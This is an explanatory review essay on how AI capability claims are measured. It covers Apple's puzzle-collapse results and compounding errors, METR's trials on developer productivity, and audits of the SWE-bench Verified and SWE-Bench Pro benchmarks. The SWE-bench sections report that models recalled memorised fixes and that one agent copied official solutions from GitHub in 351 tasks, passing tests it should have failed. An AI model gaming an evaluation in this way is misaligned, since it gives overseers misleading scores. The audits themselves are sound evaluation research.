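| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | almost 0 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model with a constant error rate per move would therefore seem to fail abruptly once researchers added enough disks. Each disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a tenfold cut in the error rate would let the model handle only about three more disks. That large improvement in reliability would look small on a chart with the number of disks on the horizontal axis.

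Some of Apple's data fit this pattern well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk towers, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk towers. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1 collapsed at nine disks, which is roughly what the formula predicts and doesn't require a new kind of failure to explain.

Other results don't fit a steady error rate. Claude solved five-disk towers almost perfectly, yet on eight-disk towers models typically went wrong after 40 or 50 moves. At one error per 50 moves, nearly half of the five-disk solutions would have failed. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle or on the position it had reached.

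Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting R1's temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing partly by chance. R1 then collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before. This shows that random choice of tokens was not the main problem, but errors could still have added up, because the most probable token can be wrong at some steps.

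In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) later studied how such errors build up. They start with the simple case in which a model has the same accuracy, p, at every step. The longest task it can finish with success rate s is then ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. Their experimental results depart from this formula because accuracy per step changes over a long task and models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

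Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention to earlier text build up together until the model produces a wrong token. Scores would then be nearly perfect on short tasks and decline on longer ones. They tested the idea on eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal, with about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. Their formula fitted many of the results closely but failed completely in one case. They offer their explanation as an alternative to Apple's "collapse of reasoning".

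Errors can also be concentrated in a few moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, gave models the best strategy for each puzzle and tested every step separately. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had low error rates throughout the Tower of Hanoi. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but o4-mini and the later GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time on large boards. They usually lost or added a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. Different models had trouble with different steps, so these errors seem to come from how each model handles text rather than from the logic of the puzzle.

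The independence assumption matters for choosing a remedy. Repeated attempts and majority votes can remove random errors, but they can't help when a model gives the same wrong answer almost every time.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about all-or-nothing scoring in a case where abilities seemed to appear suddenly rather than disappear. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that extending the trend from smaller models would not be enough to predict these abilities. If so, a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

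In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps could be a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer and the grader accepts it only if every digit is right. A model that gets 60% of digits right answers correctly 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

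Changing the measure can make a sudden jump in accuracy disappear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how accuracy rises sharply on some tasks while the probability the model assigns to each correct token improves smoothly. Tracking that probability would give forecasters some warning of a rise that exact-answer scores would not show for years.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) looked at two multiple-choice exams, where errors can't build up over a chain of steps. They followed models through training and compared the models' scores with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the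 model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), added up for each question and averaged over all questions. A model that gives four options 25% each scores 0.75, and a perfect model scores 0. All three measures began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain level.

The finding by Du and colleagues weakens the strong version of the mirage argument, but it also suggests that developers might anticipate new abilities by tracking loss during training. That method has limits. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, cites evidence that two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly on a task. The survey also discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one measure and rises smoothly on another. The answer depends on the purpose. For someone who needs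 all ten digits to be correct, the change is sudden, because the model is of little use until its score jumps.

All-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for a job that one mistake would ruin, and in Apple's puzzles it correctly showed whether models could complete the lists of moves. It was a poor guide to how close they came or why they failed. Shojaee and colleagues deserve credit for also publishing where the first errors occurred, because nobody could have tested the competing explanations without those figures.

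### Re-tests on newer models

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system produced all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They made a fresh request for every move, giving the model only a strategy to follow, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and counted the rest as votes until one move was three ahead of any other.

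Voting greatly reduces mistakes when errors are independent. If a model is right with probability p and has one plausible wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by k votes picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k). At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the chance of error per move is about one in a billion, so the system would finish all million moves about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, it would almost never finish. Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times.

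This result makes it hard to argue that any single move was beyond the model's reasoning. It doesn't contradict Apple's measurement, because Apple had asked one model to do everything in one answer, while here ordinary software divided up the task, kept track of the position and counted the votes.

Voting alone was not enough for Checker Jumping, because a model gets some steps wrong consistently. Pushkin and Abbé had their system look eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combine forecasts from the current position and the one before it. With these additions, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Each solution used about 43.5 million tokens, nearly 700 times the limit in Apple's test. The models could do the task, but they used vastly more computation than the short program that solves the puzzle at once.

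Accuracy still collapses in newer models working alone. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

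Utsho and colleagues repeat the original study's problem when they interpret their results. They propose that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while an abrupt fall would point to shallow pattern matching. But when they describe the Tower of Hanoi, they give the formula for a constant error rate and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. An abrupt fall on that puzzle therefore can't distinguish genuine reasoning from pattern matching.

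Apple's basic observation has held up so far. Language models that must write out long solutions without tools become unreliable beyond some problem size, and the 2026 tests found this in much stronger models than those of 2025. The broader claim that there is a fundamental barrier to reasoning has not held up. Models have failed to write out lists even when they knew the method, simple checks have let a small model complete a million moves, and AI systems have since proved mathematical results that were new to human experts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro now have newer successors, so even the 2026 results are a poor guide to the exact problem size at which today's best models would fail.

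## The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

Apple's researchers tested language models that worked alone. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how such models affected people's work. It asked 16 experienced programmers to do their ordinary work and used a simulated coin toss to decide whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

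In February 2026, METR published new figures that pointed towards a speedup, but it considers them unreliable. Some readers still concluded that the first finding had been reversed. Nobody has found a serious fault in the original measurement, but it covered a small group of programmers using tools that are long out of date. Some of the press read it as a finding about AI at work in general.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

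For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, describes one of the projects, jsdom, as an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

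Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on the task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens for most of the work and reported their own times. METR paid them $150 an hour.

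Earlier field studies counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's shared code). Those counts can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or developers may split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, and by measuring how long each task took.

The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. The raw averages give a slowdown of 34%. But the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. A regression that adjusts for this gives 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

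| Estimate | Time with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (102 to 139) |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. The correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed. A developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, so experience alone may not correct the error. Some developers also said that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

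The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
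- They already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

The evidence was unclear on nine other explanations and counted against the remaining six. Because the trial included so few developers, all of this is suggestive at best.

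Inexperience with the tool does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down by about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It is harder to rule out that developers did more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, which could mean more thorough work or just wordier code. If the work was more thorough, some of the extra time was useful. However, developers who said their tasks had grown in this way slowed down less than the rest.

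Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise. They wrote that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even these developers. Fortune compared the trial to the tortoise and the hare and presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. On 24 July 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, the Chinese portal Sina reported the result as news under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding cuts developers' efficiency by 19%"). The headline's figure is also slightly wrong, because a developer who takes 19% longer on each task finishes about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

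### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The trial had 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR published the results on 24 February 2026 and explained why it was changing the design (METR, 2026).

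| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that more developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, which the coin flip would require on half their tasks. Those who declined probably included many of the people who gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

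Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how much this can hide, suppose a developer has eight small fixes, which AI barely speeds up, and two large rewrites, which it speeds up enormously.

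| Tasks | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 100 minutes each | 96 minutes each | −4% |
| Two rewrites | 600 minutes each | 120 minutes each | −80% |
| All ten together | 2,000 minutes | 1,008 minutes | −50% |

If she holds back the two rewrites because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the trial will measure a speedup of 4%, although AI would halve her total working time. METR's first trial used a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives each task's proportional change equal weight. Even that method would show a 30% speedup if she submitted all ten tasks. She chooses her tasks before the coin flip, so the flip can't correct the error. Recruiting a thousand more developers like her would narrow the margin of error around the 4% without removing the bias.

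METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates for this reason, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been affected. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, because those tasks are the most like the ones developers held back. But if the tasks developers held back had also gained only 12%, including them could not have raised the overall figure above 12%. The true speedup could be very large only if the missing tasks were quite unlike those in the sample, as the developer's example of two hours against 20 would be.

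Time was also harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it difficult to say how long the first task had taken. Counting all the time the agent ran would make AI look slower than it was, but counting only the time spent giving it instructions might leave out time lost switching between tasks. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

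Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the hardest tasks, working without AI will look faster than it is, because the tasks that remain are easier. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they had AI. If so, the work done with and without AI was not equivalent, and comparing times alone misses part of the difference.

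### Whether the finding was reversed

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley pointed out that METR had said its data was too compromised for a reliable result. The 18% figure was also the larger of two estimates and came from only ten people. Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result would establish a speedup even without the selection problems.

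Still, the two trials together are better evidence that AI's effect changed than the second trial is that AI sped developers up. The ratio of working time with AI to working time without it fell by about 31%, from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 for the returning developers in the second. Treating the trials as independent and all the intervals as 95% intervals gives a range of roughly 5% to 50% for this drop. This calculation is rough because ten developers were in both trials and six were only in the first. From conversations with participants, METR also concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

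None of this shows that the first measurement was wrong. To reverse it, someone would have to show that the 16 developers worked faster with AI when using the tools of early 2025. The second trial tested different tools, mostly on different people. The 19% figure remains the best estimate for the people and tools in the first trial, although it is out of date for AI coding today and was never a good estimate for programmers in general.

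The 39-percentage-point gap between what developers felt and what METR measured also still holds, because METR's later doubts concern different data. But it too comes from 16 people. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and measure, so nobody can say whether developers using today's tools misjudge their speed by as much, or even in the same direction.

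### Self-reports and software output in 2026

*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (May 2026), a later METR survey, covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders. The median respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

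AI's effect on the speed of work can differ from its effect on the work's value, because people change what they do once a task takes less time. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but doesn't matter much to the project. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, separates the effect of AI on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and shows that these effects can differ greatly. The trials had measured something closer to the first effect.

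Several findings suggest that the survey answers are too high. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, although most of them weren't in that trial and they were answering a different question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards those with strong opinions about AI.

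In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, to study 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

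Other things changed at the company over those months, so AI may not explain the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change for other developers at the company over the same months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached by April 2026. The average effect of adoption over the whole period was smaller and depended heavily on the method, ranging from 42% in the simplest model to 14% in one of the strictest. The strictest estimates could not rule out zero effect. He and his colleagues think the strict methods understate a gain that builds up with use, but say they can't determine its size.

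Developers don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. He and colleagues can show that the company produced more code without an obvious drop in quality, but they can't show that the extra code was worth having.

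The gains were also much larger in newer repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with an estimated 12% in older ones, which could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used projects that were ten years old on average, so this difference supports Becker and colleagues' explanation of their result. However, newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

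The gains shrink further between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) summarises a paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who compared developers who used AI tools with those who didn't. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The researchers blame steps that people still do themselves. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern at 718 firms. For AI agents, they traced it to code reviews, which took longer, drew more comments and more often led to requests for changes.

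These results are compatible with a real speedup in programming. If a developer spends half of a project writing code and AI makes that part three times as fast, the whole project takes two-thirds as long as before. A study that measures only coding time will find a threefold speedup, while one that counts finished projects will find an increase of at most 50%.

A measure of output can also be too insensitive to detect a better model. US export controls cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and its users mostly switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. But more than 90%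 had been merged within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the pull requests were merged by the people who opened them, usually without anyone else's approval. The measure doesn't support the paper's title, because a merge rate this close to 100% can't show whether the stronger model let people take on harder work or finish it with less effort.

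METR's newest trial, published on 30 November as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids two of the problems that spoiled its second one. Everyone worked on the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, and nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

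The result covers one task with an easily measured goal, and METR describes it as a pilot. It estimates the gain from a newer model over an older one, which helps track how fast AI may be speeding up its own development, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It can't replace the 19% figure, because nobody in the pilot worked without AI.

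## Broken tests and remembered answers in SWE-bench

Trials with working programmers take months, so most claims about how well AI can program come from benchmarks. From 2024 until early 2026, the standard benchmark in announcements of new models was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. OpenAI had helped assemble the set, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July.

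OpenAI had found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. It had also found that models had memorized some of the published fixes, which raised scores.

### From a fixed bug to a hidden test

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub and a programmer later fixed. The programmer's pull request contained the new code and tests, which are short programs that check whether the software behaves as it should.

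To make a task, the researchers rewind the project to just before the fix. The model gets the code and the original report, and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The edited code must then pass all of the tests, which the model never sees. Some of them failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check that it hasn't broken anything else.

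This method produces realistic tasks with little effort, but the programmers wrote their tests only to check their own fixes. In one task, the report describes a program that ignores one of its settings. The developers had decided to remove the setting and show a warning, and the test requires the exact wording of that warning. The model has no access to the discussion where they chose that wording.

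*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject valid solutions or the report was too vague. OpenAI picked the 500 Verified tasks from the rest. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. If every discarded task had been impossible, the score would have roughly tripled, so some of the discarded tasks were probably fair.

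The surviving tasks are mostly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers rated 91% of them as less than an hour's work for an experienced engineer. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

### Tests that reject correct work

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It published the results on 23 February as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

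| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the report never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, which are notes in Python code that specify what kind of data a variable holds. The original programmer happened to write a function called get_annotation, and the test file loads a function of that name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails, because the test file crashes before it can check the solution.

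In sympy-18199, the tests are too broad. The bug report describes a mathematical function that misses zero as a solution to certain equations. But the original pull request fixed three separate problems with that function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the one in the bug report but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, says that test flaws caused 59.4% of the 138 failures, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI showed that the tasks were flawed, but o3 might have failed some of them even with fair tests.

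Engineers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. They judged 14 of the 40 invalid and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole set was flawed. OpenAI used more reviewers and examined more tasks, so its figure probably deserves more weight. But OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests that accepted bad work.

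### Fixes from memory

Contamination was a known risk from the start, and OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen the tasks because the projects and their fixes are public. It found clear signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require an option called edit_only, which the report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, and the model then implemented it. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing. Even so, the model could not have worked out the name from the report, and it passed because it had information about the real fix.

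OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw details out of each model, while another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced some material exactly. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini recited details of the report and the fix, including the line numbers. This shows that every tested model's training data included some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the exercise can't show how much memorization raised any model's score.

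Other researchers have tried to measure that. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study in which models could recall file locations up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% for code outside the benchmark. Models can often guess where a file is, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence of memory than the 76% alone. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes a tool that identifies contaminated tasks. Removing them lowered the ten leading Verified scores by up to 11.8%, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 71%. On tasks rated at one to four hours of work, the scores fell by more than 20%. The researchers conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder, but Verified has only about 42 of these longer tasks, so a few of them can change the result substantially.

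### The 84% ceiling

If 82 tasks are impossible to pass honestly, the best honest score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The top score in February was 80.9%, only 2.7 points below that limit. A model that reached 80.9% without remembering any answers would have solved about 97% of the sound tasks.

Remembered answers complicate this. Suppose a model passes 400 tasks, including 31 flawed ones it could pass only by remembering the fix.

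| | Tasks | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 418 | 369 | 88% |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 31 | 38% |
| All tasks | 500 | 400 | 80% |

This model can fix 88% of the bugs that have fair tests. The flawed tests alone would have lowered its score to 74%, but memory raised it to 80%. Readers can't work out either effect from the published 80% alone. The model may also have remembered some of the other 369 fixes, in which case 88% is too high.

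Models have since scored well above the 84% ceiling. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI had passed 96%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. A score of 97% means 485 passes, so if the tests were the same, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what a project's developers would do, which is partly a real skill. Some of the tasks may also have been more solvable than the reviewers thought. The 84% figure is best understood as the limit for a model that does what the report says, without luck or inside knowledge.

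### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025, because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The average fix changes 107 lines of code in four files. For the public tasks, Deng and colleagues chose projects with licences that they hoped would discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also gave the model a written list of requirements for each task, to specify what the hidden tests check. When they removed the requirements and the names of the expected functions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions.

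The early Pro scores seemed to seriously weaken the claims made for coding agents. Deng and colleagues contrasted a score of 23% on Pro with scores above 70% on Verified. A year later, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) used the same contrast to argue that contamination had inflated the Verified scores, while granting that Pro's tasks are also harder. The paper links the 23% to private code that models could not have seen, but that score comes from Pro's public tasks. The best model scored 17.8% on the private commercial tasks.

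The 23% also resulted from weak elicitation. Deng and colleagues obtained it in runs with a spending limit of $2 per task. In their main results, for which they mention no such limit, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 41.8% rather than 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% rather than 17.6%. OpenAI later wrote that scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Measured from the best result in the original paper, 43.6%, the rise is 37 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

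Other organisations relied on the benchmark by then. The Center for AI Safety used it to track progress on its public dashboard, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI reported Pro scores with its releases, and uses its coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall share at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

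If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could honestly score above 70%, yet the best had reached 80.3%. Part of the answer is that "broken" covers four different faults, and one of them makes a task easier:

- Overly strict tests reject solutions that differ from the original in some detail.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something that the tests require.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
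- Low-coverage tests check only part of the work, so incomplete solutions pass.

A later audit by Scale AI found a good example of low coverage. One task asks for a cache, which keeps data for quick reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

Low-coverage tests are too rare to explain the whole puzzle, though.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
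|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Broken tasks that should fail honest work | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of those | 76.7% | 75.4% |

A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the tasks it should have failed according to the first count, or 36 according to the second. A model can pass an overly strict test by happening to choose the same approach as the original programmer, by remembering the fix, or by looking it up.

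Agents could also look up the answers, because the fixes are on GitHub and the original set-up allowed internet access. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one unnamed leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, only 237 of those tasks still passed. The other 114 are worth almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

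Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, employed 23 engineers for 404 hours to fix the benchmark. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. When they changed a task's instructions to fix a confirmed flaw, a second engineer who had never seen the original had to solve the task using only the new instructions. They left the hidden tests almost untouched, because loosening a test to suit the instructions would change what the benchmark measures. One repaired task asks the model to list the applications on a Mac. The old instructions led models to report "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", so every earlier run failed. After they added an instruction to omit ".app", all five systems they tried solved the task.

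The 480 changed or dropped tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken. For 223 of them, the only change was to the files that control grading, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. This strongly suggests that most of the top models' remaining failures on the old version came from flaws in the tasks. At least one model solved each remaining task, which Dan and colleagues take as confirmation that every task is solvable. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that remembers a fix from its training can pass an unfair test. They blocked the internet during the test but acknowledge that they could not prevent such remembering.

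### The timing of the retraction

OpenAI's change of mind looked convenient to some people. Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026). The headline accuses OpenAI of a double standard, and the article quotes the complaint that OpenAI calls a benchmark authoritative when it wins and faulty when it loses. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

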